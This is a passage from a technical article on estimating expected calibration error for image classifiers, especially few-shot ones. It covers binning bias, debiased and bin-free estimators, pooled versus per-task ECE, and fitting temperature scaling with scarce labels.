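\text{ECE of a calibrated classifier} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}
$$

where $s$ is the mean of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ over the bins. If every confidence is near 0.7, $s$ is 0.46 and the formula gives these values:

| Test images | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.082 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
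| 50,000 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

With 1,000 images and 100 bins, the measured calibration error is 0.12 for a classifier whose true calibration error is zero. Halving the measured error takes four times as many images or a quarter as many bins.

A calibrated classifier's measured ECE also depends on its confidences, because $s$ falls to 0.22 at a confidence of 0.95 and 0.10 at 0.99. On 1,000 images with 15 bins, a calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.02 if its confidences were near 0.95, and 0.045 if they were near 0.7. A reader might wrongly conclude that the less confident classifier is worse calibrated.

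The bias is largest for the best-calibrated classifiers, so subtracting the value in the table from the measured ECE overcorrects for a miscalibrated one. For example, if accuracy is near 0.7 and confidence is too high by the same amount on every image, then with 1,000 images and 15 bins, a true error of 0.05 gives an average ECE of about 0.061, and a true error of 0.15 gives 0.150. When the true gap is large, chance increases the measured gap in some bins and decreases it in others, and these changes cancel.

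### When the bins don't matter

If average confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the inner sums in the formula all have the same sign, so taking absolute values before or after adding them gives the same total. ECE then equals overall average confidence minus overall accuracy. This is why the five equal-width bins in the ten-prediction example gave 0.143, which is the average confidence of 0.743 minus the accuracy of 0.6.

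When the signs are mixed, ECE is larger than this overall gap. In *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020) prove a version of this for the true calibration error, which is at least average confidence minus accuracy. They write this difference as the average confidence on wrong predictions multiplied by the error rate, minus the average of (1 − confidence) on right predictions multiplied by the accuracy. For classifier A, this is 0.2 × 0.99 − 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.19.

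Kalampalikis and colleagues provide an example, though not a few-shot one. They trained a network on 80% of the training images in SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, and tested it on altered versions of the test images. Its accuracy was 44.53%, and its ECE was 47.06% whether they used 10, 15, 100 or 500 bins. The paper doesn't explain why, but the network was probably overconfident in practically every bin. Its average confidence would then be about 91.6%, and the choice of bins would not change the ECE.

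The number of bins affects ECE much more when a classifier is close to calibrated. On ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, Kalampalikis and colleagues found that the ECE of a Bayesian method rose from 2.28% with 10 bins to 7.19% with 500. Most of the 7.19% could be noise. With 500 bins and 10,000 images, the formula gives an ECE of about 7% even for a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

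An evaluator can check whether an ECE depends on the bins by comparing it with the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy. If the two are close, nearly all the miscalibration is in one direction. If ECE is much larger, the excess comes from overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel in the average, from noise, or from both.

### Measuring the bias by simulation

Nobody knows the true calibration error on real images, so the bias can't be measured directly. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) instead simulated classifiers whose true error they could calculate. They start with a distribution of confidences and a curve that gives the true accuracy at each confidence. They draw $n$ confidences, randomly mark each prediction as correct with the probability given by the curve, and compute ECE. They repeat this 1,000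 times and estimate the bias as the average ECE minus the true error.

To make the simulations realistic, they fitted both ingredients to the outputs of ten real networks of four designs, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The fit is only approximate. The largest gap between the average simulated ECE and the real one was 3.4 percentage points, for a network with an ECE of 23.1%.

Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidences like those of a CIFAR-10 network. They drew a million samples of 200 predictions each and computed the ECE of each sample with 15 equal-width bins. The classifier consistently appeared badly miscalibrated. With so few predictions, ECE is also hard to interpret when a classifier really is miscalibrated. In another simulation with 200 predictions, an ECE of 12% could mean a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences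 were distributed.

They also tested how large a true calibration error has to be for reliable detection, using a test that wrongly flags 5% of calibrated classifiers. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, the error had to be above 10 points to be detected reliably. Many few-shot test sets have only a few hundred images, so a low ECE on one of them is weak evidence of good calibration.

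Throughout these experiments, Roelofs and colleagues measured the squared gap and took the square root at the end, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with ordinary ECE.

### Equal width or equal mass

Equal-width bins are the usual choice, but they work badly when most confidences are high. With ten bins, if 900 of 1,000 images have a confidence above 0.9, the top bin holds 900 and the other nine hold 100 in total. Equal-mass bins divide the crowded region more finely and avoid nearly empty bins. But their edges depend on each classifier's confidences, so two classifiers tested on the same images get different bins.

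In simulations fitted to real networks, Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins had lower bias than equal-width bins for every bin-based method they tried. The advantage was smaller for ImageNet, where confidences were less concentrated near 1.

This result doesn't necessarily apply to ordinary ECE, because squaring the gaps gives much more weight to large gaps in sparse bins. Suppose a calibrated classifier has a confidence of about 0.99 on 900 images and confidences of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 on 25 images each. With the squared gap, chance alone gives a typical error of 0.028 for ten equal-width bins, four of which hold only 25 images, and 0.017 for ten equal-mass bins. With the absolute gap, the figures are 0.009 and 0.011, so equal-mass bins are slightly worse.

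More recent evidence favours equal-mass bins for the absolute gap too. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, compared 16 ways to estimate this gap on 176 yes-or-no classifiers for tabular data, using artificial labels so that the true error was known. Fifteen equal-mass bins did as well as the paper's default method, described below, while 15 equal-width bins did significantly worse than that method. Equal-mass bins therefore seem the better default, although the evidence comes from tabular data rather than images and from test sets of at least 915 examples.

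### Absolute or squared gaps

Ordinary ECE averages the absolute gaps. The common alternative averages their squares and takes the square root:

$$
\text{Squared version} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,(a_m-c_m)^2}
$$

For classifier C, this gives 0.102, compared with 0.09 for ordinary ECE. With the same bins, it is never lower than ordinary ECE, and is higher whenever the gaps differ in size, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. Wenger and colleagues prove the same ordering for the true errors. Some papers call both versions "ECE", so it helps to check the formula before comparing numbers.

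The absolute version is easier to explain to a user because it is an average gap in percentage points. The squared version depends on the bins even when all the miscalibration is in the same direction. For the network with an ECE of 47.06%, the squared version rose from 47.45% with 10 bins to 49.01% with 500. But its bias is easier to correct.

The correction subtracts the part of each squared gap that chance would produce. For a bin with $n_m$ images and accuracy $a_m$, a good estimate of that part is $a_m(1-a_m)/(n_m-1)$, which gives the debiased estimator:

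$$
\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\left[(a_m-c_m)^2-\frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m-1}\right]
$$

Suppose a bin has 50 images, an accuracy of 0.64 and an average confidence of 0.70. The squared gap is 0.0036, but the expected contribution from chance alone is 0.0047, so the corrected value is −0.0011. Negative values in single bins are normal and should stay in the sum, because they balance the bins where chance made the gap too large. If the total is negative, researchers usually report zero. The correction removes the average overstatement caused by chance, but not the understatement caused by wide bins. It requires at least two images in every bin.

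Sun and colleagues' confidence interval uses a corrected estimate of this kind. The 95% interval includes zero only if the estimate is below a threshold that a calibrated classifier would exceed about 5% of the time, so it can also be used to test calibration. This test is similar to the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which checks logistic regression by comparing expected and observed counts in groups of similar predictions. The main difference is that the Hosmer-Lemeshow test divides each squared difference by the expected count, while squared ECE divides by the number of images in the bin.

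### Letting the data choose the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues propose a different remedy, the monotone sweep, which chooses the number of bins automatically. The method assumes that a classifier's true accuracy doesn't fall as its confidence rises. If the measured accuracy is lower in a higher-confidence bin, the bins are probably too small.

The sweep starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time, recomputing all the bins each time. It stops when any bin has lower accuracy than the bin before it, and uses the previous number of bins. Suppose four bins have accuracies of 0.55, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.88, but five bins have 0.56, 0.54, 0.70, 0.77 and 0.90. The second of the five accuracies is lower than the first, so the sweep computes ECE with four bins.

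In the simulations fitted to real networks, the sweep's average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimator with 15 equal-mass bins. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated classifiers. In one simulation of such classifiers, the best number of bins was four or fewer, and the sweep tended to choose a poor number. Both methods generally had lower bias than standard ECE, so the choice between them depends on whether the evaluator expects the classifier to be well calibrated, for example after recalibration.

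Bias can also lead a developer to choose the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning on each of their ten networks. When they selected the best method using standard ECE, it matched the one selected using their best estimate of the true error for 3 of the 10 networks, about what random picking would achieve. When they used the sweep instead, it matched for 7.

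The sweep was right wherever standard ECE was right, and in four more cases, but ten networks trained on three datasets are a small sample. The comparison may also favour the sweep, because Roelofs and colleagues estimated the true error with fitted curves that always rise with confidence, and the sweep makes the same assumption. The result still shows that how ECE is computed can determine which recalibration method looks best.

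### How the best number of bins grows

More bins reduce the cancellation but add noise, so the best number depends on the size of the test set. Futami and Fujisawa worked out how, for yes-or-no predictions. Their result also applies to confidence if "yes" means that the predicted class is right. They assume that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, by at most $L$ times the change in confidence. For $M$ equal-width bins, they show that the average error of ECE is at most

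$$
\frac{1+L}{M}+\sqrt{\frac{2M\ln 2}{n}}
$$

The left term limits how much wide bins can understate the calibration error, and it shrinks as bins are added. The right term limits the noise and grows as $\sqrt{M/n}$, as in the formula for a calibrated classifier. Their sum is smallest when $M$ grows in proportion to $n^{1/3}$, and the limit on the estimate's error then falls in proportion to $1/n^{1/3}$. With eight times as many images, the best number of bins doubles but the limit only halves. Futami and Fujisawa get the same rates for equal-mass bins, and show that binning can't improve on them even if the accuracy curve is very smooth.

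The rates are more useful than the exact numbers. With 1,000 images and $L = 1$, the expression is smallest at about 23 bins, where it guarantees only that the average error is below 0.27. The expression covers the worst case, and a nearly calibrated classifier needs far fewer than 23 bins.

### Top class or every class

Class-wise ECE checks the probabilities of all classes, not just the confidence (the probability of the predicted class). For each class, the evaluator groups all the images by their predicted probability of that class and compares those probabilities with how often the class occurs in each group. The evaluator then averages the results over the classes.

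This average becomes very small when there are many classes. The gaps for one class can't add up to more than the class's average probability plus its frequency. These limits add up to 2 over all $N$ classes, so class-wise ECE can't exceed $2/N$, which is 0.4 for five classes but only 0.002 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A low class-wise ECE may therefore just reflect the number of classes. Adding up the errors of the classes instead of averaging them avoids this.

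Checking all the probabilities jointly takes far more bins. For $N$ classes, the scheme that Sun and colleagues use for full calibration has $m^{N-1}$ bins, where $m$ sets how fine the division is. Five classes with $m = 10$ need 10,000 bins. They also define an intermediate version that checks only the $k$ largest probabilities, in order of size. Checking the top two would test whether the second choice is right as often as its probability implies. This suits few-shot work because "second choice", unlike "class 3", means the same thing in every task, but binning two probabilities together still takes many more images than binning one.

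### Replacing the bins with a fitted classifier

Berta, Braun and colleagues avoid bins altogether. Their estimator, V-ECE, splits the test predictions into five parts. It fits a recalibration model on four of them, then uses it on the fifth to judge whether each confidence is too high or too low. After each part has had its turn, the estimate for confidence is

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,(r_i-\hat{p}_i)
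$$

where $d_i$ is 1 if the model puts the true accuracy above the stated confidence, −1 if it puts it below, and 0 if the two are equal. As before, $r_i$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

If the model predicts every direction correctly, the average of this estimate over new data equals the true calibration error. Each wrong direction subtracts from the total, so a poor model makes the estimate too low on average. Ordinary ECE is too high on average because it uses the same images to find the gaps and to measure them. The new estimator needs only the direction of each error, so even a crude model can work well. Mistakes about direction are most likely where confidence is nearly right, and these change the estimate little.

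The same calculation can separate overconfidence from underconfidence. For classifier C, overconfidence contributes 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 and underconfidence 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. They add up to its ECE of 0.09, and their difference is the overall gap of 0.03.

The default recalibration model starts with temperature scaling and adds a correction made of many small decision trees. In the benchmark of binary classifiers, most methods that used the same data for fitting and measurement overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials. V-ECE and its variants did so in 13% to 34%. The default typically recovered 84% of the true error. For the error over every class, it recovered 72% and was the most accurate of the five methods tested.

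Bins are still useful despite these results. For yes-or-no classifiers, 15 equal-mass bins were about as accurate, and methods that fit and measure on the same data were better at ranking models by their absolute error. The benchmark also contained no image classifiers. On a few-shot test set with 200 images, each recalibration model would learn from only 160 examples, so it might often get the direction wrong and make the estimate too low. Berta and colleagues offer their method as a lower bound on average, so it is useful alongside a binned ECE, which is probably too high.

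### A default for small test sets

For a test set of a few hundred to a few thousand images, a sensible default is to report ECE with 5, 10 and 15 equal-mass bins. The evaluator should choose one of these bin counts for the main result in advance, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one later. The evaluator should also report average confidence minus accuracy alongside that result.

Each ECE also needs the value that a calibrated classifier would get. The evaluator can simulate this with the classifier's own confidences:

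1. Mark each prediction right with a probability equal to its confidence, and wrong otherwise.
2. Compute ECE from these artificial outcomes, using the same bins.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, then report the average and the value that 95% of the results fall below.

The simulation treats images as independent, which isn't quite true of queries from the same 75-image episode.

The table shows what to expect with 1,000 images if accuracy is near 0.7 and confidence is 0.065 too high on every image.

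| Bins | Average ECE | Calibrated classifier, average | Calibrated classifier, 95% below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.068 | 0.037 | 0.052 |
| 15 | 0.072 | 0.045 | 0.060 |

The measured ECE is above the 95% value in every row, but the margin is twice as large with 5 bins as with 15. Extra bins only add noise here, because the classifier is miscalibrated in the same way at every level of confidence. With too few bins, a classifier like C, which is underconfident on some images and overconfident on others, could look much better calibrated than it is. Checking the rows for 10 and 15 bins helps to detect this.

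With 200 images and five bins, the 95% value rises to about 0.09, so an ECE of 0.08 would be compatible with perfect calibration. The overall gap is a more sensitive check for consistent overconfidence or underconfidence. For a calibrated classifier with 200 images and confidences near 0.7, it would usually stay within 0.064 of zero, so a gap of 0.08 would be good evidence of overconfidence.

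## Calibration error over many small tasks: pooled or averaged

A typical few-shot evaluation has 600 tasks with 75 queries each, which gives 45,000 predictions. Pooling puts all the predictions into one set of bins and computes ECE once. Averaging computes ECE for each task and takes the mean. For a well-calibrated classifier, the averaged value can be more than 20 times the pooled one, and papers don't always state which they report.

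### Why the order matters for ECE

Accuracy and NLL are averages over images. If every task has the same number of queries, the mean of the task averages equals the average over all the images. If tasks differ in size, the two can differ. For example, if a classifier gets 90% right on a task with 30 queries and 60% right on one with 150, the mean of the two accuracies is 75%, but the classifier gets 65% of all 180 queries right.

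For ECE, the order matters even when the tasks are the same size, because the formula takes absolute values. Suppose there are $T$ tasks with $q$ queries each, and every task uses the same bin edges. Let $D_{tm}$ be the total of $r_i-\hat{p}_i$ over the queries of task $t$ that fall in bin $m$, where $r_i$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$
\text{averaged ECE} = \frac{1}{Tq}\sum_{m}\sum_{t}\big|D_{tm}\big|, \qquad
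\text{pooled ECE} = \frac{1}{Tq}\sum_{m}\Big|\sum_{t}D_{tm}\Big|
$$

Pooled ECE can't exceed averaged ECE, for the same reason that merging two bins can't raise ECE. When a bin is overconfident in one task and underconfident in another, pooling cancels the two gaps. This removes most of the differences due to chance, but also real differences between tasks.

### A perfectly calibrated classifier on 75 queries

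Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated, with every confidence close to 0.7. In one task with 75 queries, 15 equal-mass bins hold five images each. The accuracy in a bin can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so it is always at least 0.1 away from 0.7. Weighting each possible gap by its probability gives an expected ECE of 0.17. (The approximate bias formula for a calibrated classifier gives 0.16.)

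| Bins | Averaged over tasks of 75 queries | Pooled over 600 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.096 | 0.004 |
| 15 | 0.173 | 0.007 |

Without chance variation, every value in the table would be zero. Running more tasks doesn't bring the averaged error closer to zero, because 6,000 tasks would only give a more precise estimate of 0.173. Pooling works better because each of the 15 bins then holds 3,000 images instead of five.

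Averaged ECE also depends on details unrelated to calibration. With equal-width bins, a calibrated classifier that gives every image a confidence near 0.7 fills only one or two bins, so its value is near the top of the table. A calibrated classifier that separates easy images from hard ones is more useful, but it fills more bins and gets a worse value. The number of queries matters too. Lafargue and colleagues got their narrowest accuracy intervals for 1-shot tasks with one query per class. A 5-way task then has only five queries, and averaged ECE would be 0.17 even with a single bin.

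The pooled values assume that the 45,000 predictions are independent, but tasks reuse images. Snell and Zemel (2020), in *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes*, tested on 3,000 tasks drawn from 50 bird species. At 75 queries per task, that makes 225,000 predictions from roughly 3,000 photographs, so each photograph was used as a query about 75 times. If the predictions were independent, a calibrated classifier with confidences near 0.7 would get a pooled ECE of 0.003 with 15 bins. If the effective sample size were only the number of photographs, it would get about 0.026. The correct value is between the two, because each photograph appears with different support images and different competing species.

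### What pooling hides

Suppose a classifier's confidence is close to 0.8 on every image, but its accuracy is 0.7 in half of the tasks and 0.9 in the other half. Over all the tasks, 80% of its predictions are right, so its pooled ECE is zero apart from sampling noise, even though its confidence is off by 0.10 in every task. This could happen if some tasks are harder or have worse support sets, and the classifier's confidence doesn't reflect the difference.

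The table compares this classifier with one that has the same confidences and an accuracy of 0.8 in every task. Both are tested on 600 tasks with 75 queries each.

| | Calibrated in every task | Wrong by 0.10 in every task |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ECE, 15 bins | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Averaged ECE, 15 bins | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Averaged ECE, 1 bin | 0.04 | 0.10 |

With 15 bins, the averaged calibration errors of the two classifiers barely differ, because most of each value is noise. With one bin the difference is clear, but the calibrated classifier's average is still above zero.

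Pooled ECE suits someone who fits classifiers for thousands of users and wants to know how often predictions made with 80% confidence are right across all users. A hospital that fits one classifier to one support set needs to know how far that classifier's confidences are likely to be off. This is the calibration error within a task, which averaged ECE estimates poorly when tasks are small.

Choosing between pooling and averaging is easier when each fitted classifier is tested on many images, as in the usual tests of CLIP. With 10,000 test images, chance adds little to ECE, so the evaluator can compute ECE for each support set and average the results. Pooling would help little and could hide differences between support sets.

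### Measuring the spread between tasks

For small tasks, a good solution is to report pooled ECE together with a measure of how much calibration varies between tasks. For each task, the evaluator computes the gap $g_t$, which is average confidence minus accuracy. The standard deviation of these gaps across tasks is too large as it stands, because 75 queries give a noisy accuracy. But the noise is easy to estimate and subtract. The gap is the mean of $q$ values of $\hat{p}_i-r_i$, one per query. If these values have variance $s_t^2$ within task $t$, chance contributes about $s_t^2/q$ to the variance of the gap. The corrected spread is therefore

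$$
\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(g_t)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{s_t^2}{q}}
$$

If the number under the root is negative, the evaluator reports zero.

For the classifier that is miscalibrated by 0.10 in every task, the gaps have a variance of about 0.012, of which 0.002 is noise. The corrected spread is the square root of 0.010, or 0.10, which matches the true miscalibration. For the classifier that is calibrated in every task, the gaps have a variance of 0.002, all of it noise, so the corrected spread is close to zero. With 600 independent tasks, it would seldom exceed about 0.015 by chance.

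The correction needs at least two queries per task. Tasks usually have the same number of queries for every class, and this fixed mix makes accuracy slightly less noisy than the formula assumes, so the correction subtracts slightly too much. Resampling whole tasks gives an interval for the spread, as it does for pooled ECE.

The spread shows only whether a task's confidences are too high or too low overall, so it can miss a mix of overconfidence and underconfidence like classifier C's. To check for this, the evaluator can compute the debiased squared ECE in each task, with perhaps five bins, and average it over the tasks, keeping any negative values.

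### How to tell which version a paper used

When a paper doesn't describe the calculation, its numbers can sometimes settle the question. Averaged ECE has a floor that depends on accuracy $a$, the number of classes $N$ and the number of queries $q$. A calibrated prediction with confidence $p$ is right or wrong with variance $p(1-p)$. Confidence can't be lower than $1/N$, so this variance is at least $(1-p)/N$. Over all the predictions, it averages at least $(1-a)/N$. Even with a single bin, a calibrated classifier's averaged ECE should therefore be at least about

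$$
0.80\,\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{Nq}}
$$

More bins can only raise the averaged error, and miscalibration normally raises it too. For 5-way tasks with 75 queries each and an accuracy of 75%, the floor is 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. A classifier would get close to this floor only if it gave every image a confidence of either 0.2 or 1. A much lower published value almost certainly comes from pooled predictions.

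### What few-shot papers do

Snell and Zemel write that they computed their calibration scores on 3,000 random tasks, which could mean either pooled or averaged scores. Their test script, *test.py*, pools the tasks for ECE. By default, it runs five batches of 600 tasks, joins the logits and true classes from all five, and calls the ECE function once. It averages accuracy task by task.

The script also saves the logits and true classes. If the rows stay in task order, anyone who runs the script can compute the spread between tasks from the saved file without running the classifier again.

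Three later papers report ECE values that are consistent only with pooling. The table compares a low ECE from each with the floor for averaged ECE at the same accuracy. *Shallow Bayesian Meta Learning for Real-World Few-Shot Recognition* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) tests a classifier called MetaQDA. *Bayesian Evidential Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (Linghu, Lou and colleagues, 2022) tests a training method that can be added to existing few-shot classifiers. *Revisiting Logistic-softmax Likelihood in Bayesian Meta-learning for Few-shot Classification* (Ke, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tests a method closely related to Snell and Zemel's.

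| Paper | Task | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Floor for averaged ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | miniImageNet, 5-shot | 72.6% | 0.45% | 2.2% |
| Linghu and colleagues | miniImageNet, 1-shot | 48.4% | 0.11% | about 3% |
| Ke and colleagues | Birds, 5-shot | 79.1% | 0.5% | 1.9% |

Zhang and colleagues give the formula for ECE and the number of bins (20), but not how they combined the tasks. They measured accuracy on 600 tasks with 15 queries per class. If they pooled the same 600 tasks for ECE, a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same accuracy and a wide range of confidences would have an ECE of roughly half a percentage point by chance. In that case, their ECE of 0.45% after temperature scaling is about as low as the test could show.

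Linghu and colleagues' result is harder to interpret. They write that they averaged ECE over all the test episodes, which can't be literally true if they calculated ECE in the usual way. Accuracy on a task with 75 queries moves in steps of 1.3 percentage points. For averaged ECE to be 0.11%, average confidence in a typical task would have to match accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points, so it would have to track the number of correct answers almost exactly. Linghu and colleagues mention 16 query images for their episodes. The floor is still 2.9% if that means 16 per class, and higher if it means 16 in total.

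They may have averaged each bin's accuracy and confidence totals over the episodes before taking the absolute differences. That would be the same as pooling, though it could loosely be called averaging over episodes. Whatever they did, a reader who follows their description will get much higher numbers than theirs and may wrongly conclude that the new classifier is badly calibrated. They also don't give the number of bins.

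Ke and colleagues computed their scores on 3,000 tasks and took the results for competing methods from Snell and Zemel. That comparison is fair only if both papers combined tasks in the same way, which they seem to have done. Ke and colleagues also report maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which can't be lower than ECE with the same bins. On miniImageNet it is 1.5% at an accuracy of 63.8%, below the 2.5% floor for averaged ECE at that accuracy.

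These four papers from 2020 to 2023 show that pooling has been in use for years, often without a clear description, but they can't establish current practice. They also aren't entirely independent evidence of what researchers usually do. Ke and colleagues follow the evaluation protocol of an earlier method, Deep Kernel Transfer, and Snell and Zemel built their code on that method's code, as they note in the readme of *ove polya gamma gp*.

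Snell and Zemel use averaging elsewhere in the same paper. In an experiment on Iris, a dataset with measurements of 150 flowers from three species, they computed ECE with 10 bins on each of 200 random splits and averaged the results. They repeated this with between 1 and 30 training flowers per species. If all the other flowers went into the test set, it shrank from 147 flowers to 60 as the training set grew. For a calibrated classifier with similar confidences throughout, chance alone would then make the averaged ECE about 1.6 times as high with 60 test flowers as with 147. Calibration can therefore seem to get worse with more training data only because the test set is smaller.

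They also averaged over tasks when they tested whether a classifier could detect images from classes outside the task. They computed the AUC separately for each of 1,000 tasks. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen outside image looks more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen image from the task's own classes. Averaging is safe here because AUC is itself an average over pairs of images, with no absolute values, so a small task makes it noisier but doesn't push it up or down.

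## Recalibrating when labels are scarce

A classifier with a poor ECE or NLL may only need its confidence turned up or down. Temperature scaling does this after fitting, by dividing all the logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$:

$$
p_{ic} = \frac{e^{z_{ic}/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_{ij}/T}}
$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature brings them closer together, which lowers confidence, and a lower temperature raises confidence. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

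The usual choice is the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on labelled images that the classifier didn't learn from. The search takes about ten steps and a fraction of a second, according to Guo and colleagues. It is easy because NLL is a convex function of $1/T$, with the slope

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{c=1}^{N} p_{ic}\,z_{ic} - z_{i,y_i}\Big)
$$

At the best temperature this slope is zero, so the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected under the scaled probabilities. If the predicted class's logit exceeds all the others by the same amount on every image, confidence then equals accuracy.

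Some papers instead choose the $T$ with the lowest ECE, which is a rougher target because ECE jumps whenever an image's confidence crosses the edge of a bin. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) warn in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that an infinite temperature minimises ECE, since it makes every prediction uniform. For the usual ECE, this happens only at infinity, where all the classes tie. Any finite temperature leaves the predicted classes unchanged, so classifier A's ECE would rise towards 0.60 as $T$ grows.

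### The three classifiers before and after scaling

The logit for classifier A's predicted class is 5.98 higher than the logit for each other class, which gives a confidence of 0.99. A confidence of 0.80, with 0.05 for each other class, needs a difference of ln 16, or 2.77. The best temperature is therefore 5.98/2.77, or about 2.16. The table shows the same calculation for B and C.

| Classifier | Best $T$ | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
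|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.16 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0 | 1.21 | 0.78 |
| B | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Before scaling, B had a better ECE and NLL than A. After scaling, A is ahead on accuracy and NLL, and the two tie on ECE. A's only problem was one wrong scale, which accounted for 0.43 of its NLL. C still has the lowest NLL, although scaling barely helps it.

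Reporting the scores before and after scaling shows this difference. If NLL falls a lot, much of the problem was the overall level of confidence. If it falls only a little, the classifier may already have been well calibrated, like B, or it may have a fault that a single temperature can't fix, like C.

An ensemble's accuracy can change if it applies the temperature before averaging its members' probabilities. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes this approach, with one shared temperature scaling each member's logits. Suppose three members give "sparrow" probabilities of 0.99, 0.30 and 0.30, with "finch" as the only alternative. Their average is 0.53, so the ensemble predicts a sparrow. Applying $T = 0.5$ to each member lowers the average to 0.44, and the prediction becomes a finch.

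Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, recommend averaging the ensemble members' probabilities and then fitting one temperature to the result. This keeps the predicted classes and corrects for the drop in confidence that averaging tends to cause. In their tests with small training sets, it could halve the ECE of a standard ensemble.

### Why the support set is the wrong place to fit T

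The support images are the only labelled images that every few-shot user has. But a classifier often gets all of them right, and then lowering the temperature $T$ keeps reducing the support NLL, just as enlarging the weights would. Fitting $T$ on the support images therefore drives $T$ towards zero and confidence towards 1.

A mistake on the support set would keep the fit from pushing confidence toward 1, but the confidence would still be too high. With 24 of 25 support images right, the fit would give classifier A a confidence of 0.96, while its accuracy on queries is 0.80.

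Prototypical networks have the same problem, even though they fit no weights to the support set. With one image per class, each support image is its own class average, so its distance from that average is zero.

Cross-validation gives a less biased estimate. In a 5-way 5-shot task, the evaluator can hold out one image per class, fit the classifier to the other four, and repeat this five times to get 25 held-out predictions for choosing $T$. These predictions come from 4-shot classifiers, but the user will deploy a 5-shot one. If the 4-shot classifiers are right 76% of the time and otherwise behave like A, the chosen temperature will be about 2.36, and the deployed classifier will be underconfident by 4 percentage points. Its logits may also have a different scale, which would add to the error.

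Sampling noise is a bigger problem than the missing shot. Accuracy measured on 25 images has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points when the true value is 80%. A classifier that is right 95% of the time has about a 28% chance of getting all 25 held-out predictions right, and the fitted temperature then goes to zero again. Setting a lower limit on $T$ in advance is a sensible safeguard. Cross-validation isn't possible with one image per class.

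### How many labels a temperature needs

Suppose an evaluator has $n$ fresh labelled images for a classifier like A, whose only fault is the scale of its logits. Under standard large-sample theory, estimating $T$ from these images gives an NLL about $1/(2n)$ higher, on average, than using the best temperature. With 50 labels the increase is 0.01, far less than the 0.43 that A gains from temperature scaling.

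An error in $T$ that hardly affects NLL, which is nearly flat around its minimum, can still noticeably raise ECE. The fitted confidence matches the accuracy on those $n$ images, which typically differs from the true accuracy by $0.8\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/n}$. This difference is about 4.5 percentage points with 50 labels, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 1,000 labels.

*Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) fitted the temperature $T$ to random subsets drawn from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured ECE on 5,000 others. ECE was 0.0244 with 250 calibration labels and 0.0106 with all 5,000. Going from 2,500 labels to 5,000 made almost no difference.

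Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, needed far fewer labels to calibrate 35 vision-language models, the family that includes CLIP. ECE levelled off after 40 to 50 calibration images, close to its value with the full calibration set. This held even for ImageNet, where 50 images leave at least 950 classes without an example. The models' average ECE after scaling was around 0.05, so the effect of a small error in $T$ may have been hard to see. The models also classified images from the class names alone, without fitting to any labelled images, so the result may not hold for few-shot classifiers.

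*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a study outside image classification, shows how unstable a temperature can be in a small group. The model's decisions fall into groups, each with its own temperature. Average ECE was 0.089 with 10 labels per group and 0.078 with 320, so most of the benefit came early. But when different items were used for fitting, the correction varied by 3% in one large group and by 29% in a group of 25 items.

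More flexible corrections need more labels. Vector scaling fits two numbers per class, and matrix scaling, which mixes all the logits together, fits 110 numbers for ten classes. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on as few as 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that both methods overfitted validation sets as small as 50 images, with no significant advantage over a single temperature. Tu and colleagues needed about 5,000 images for vector scaling to work well.

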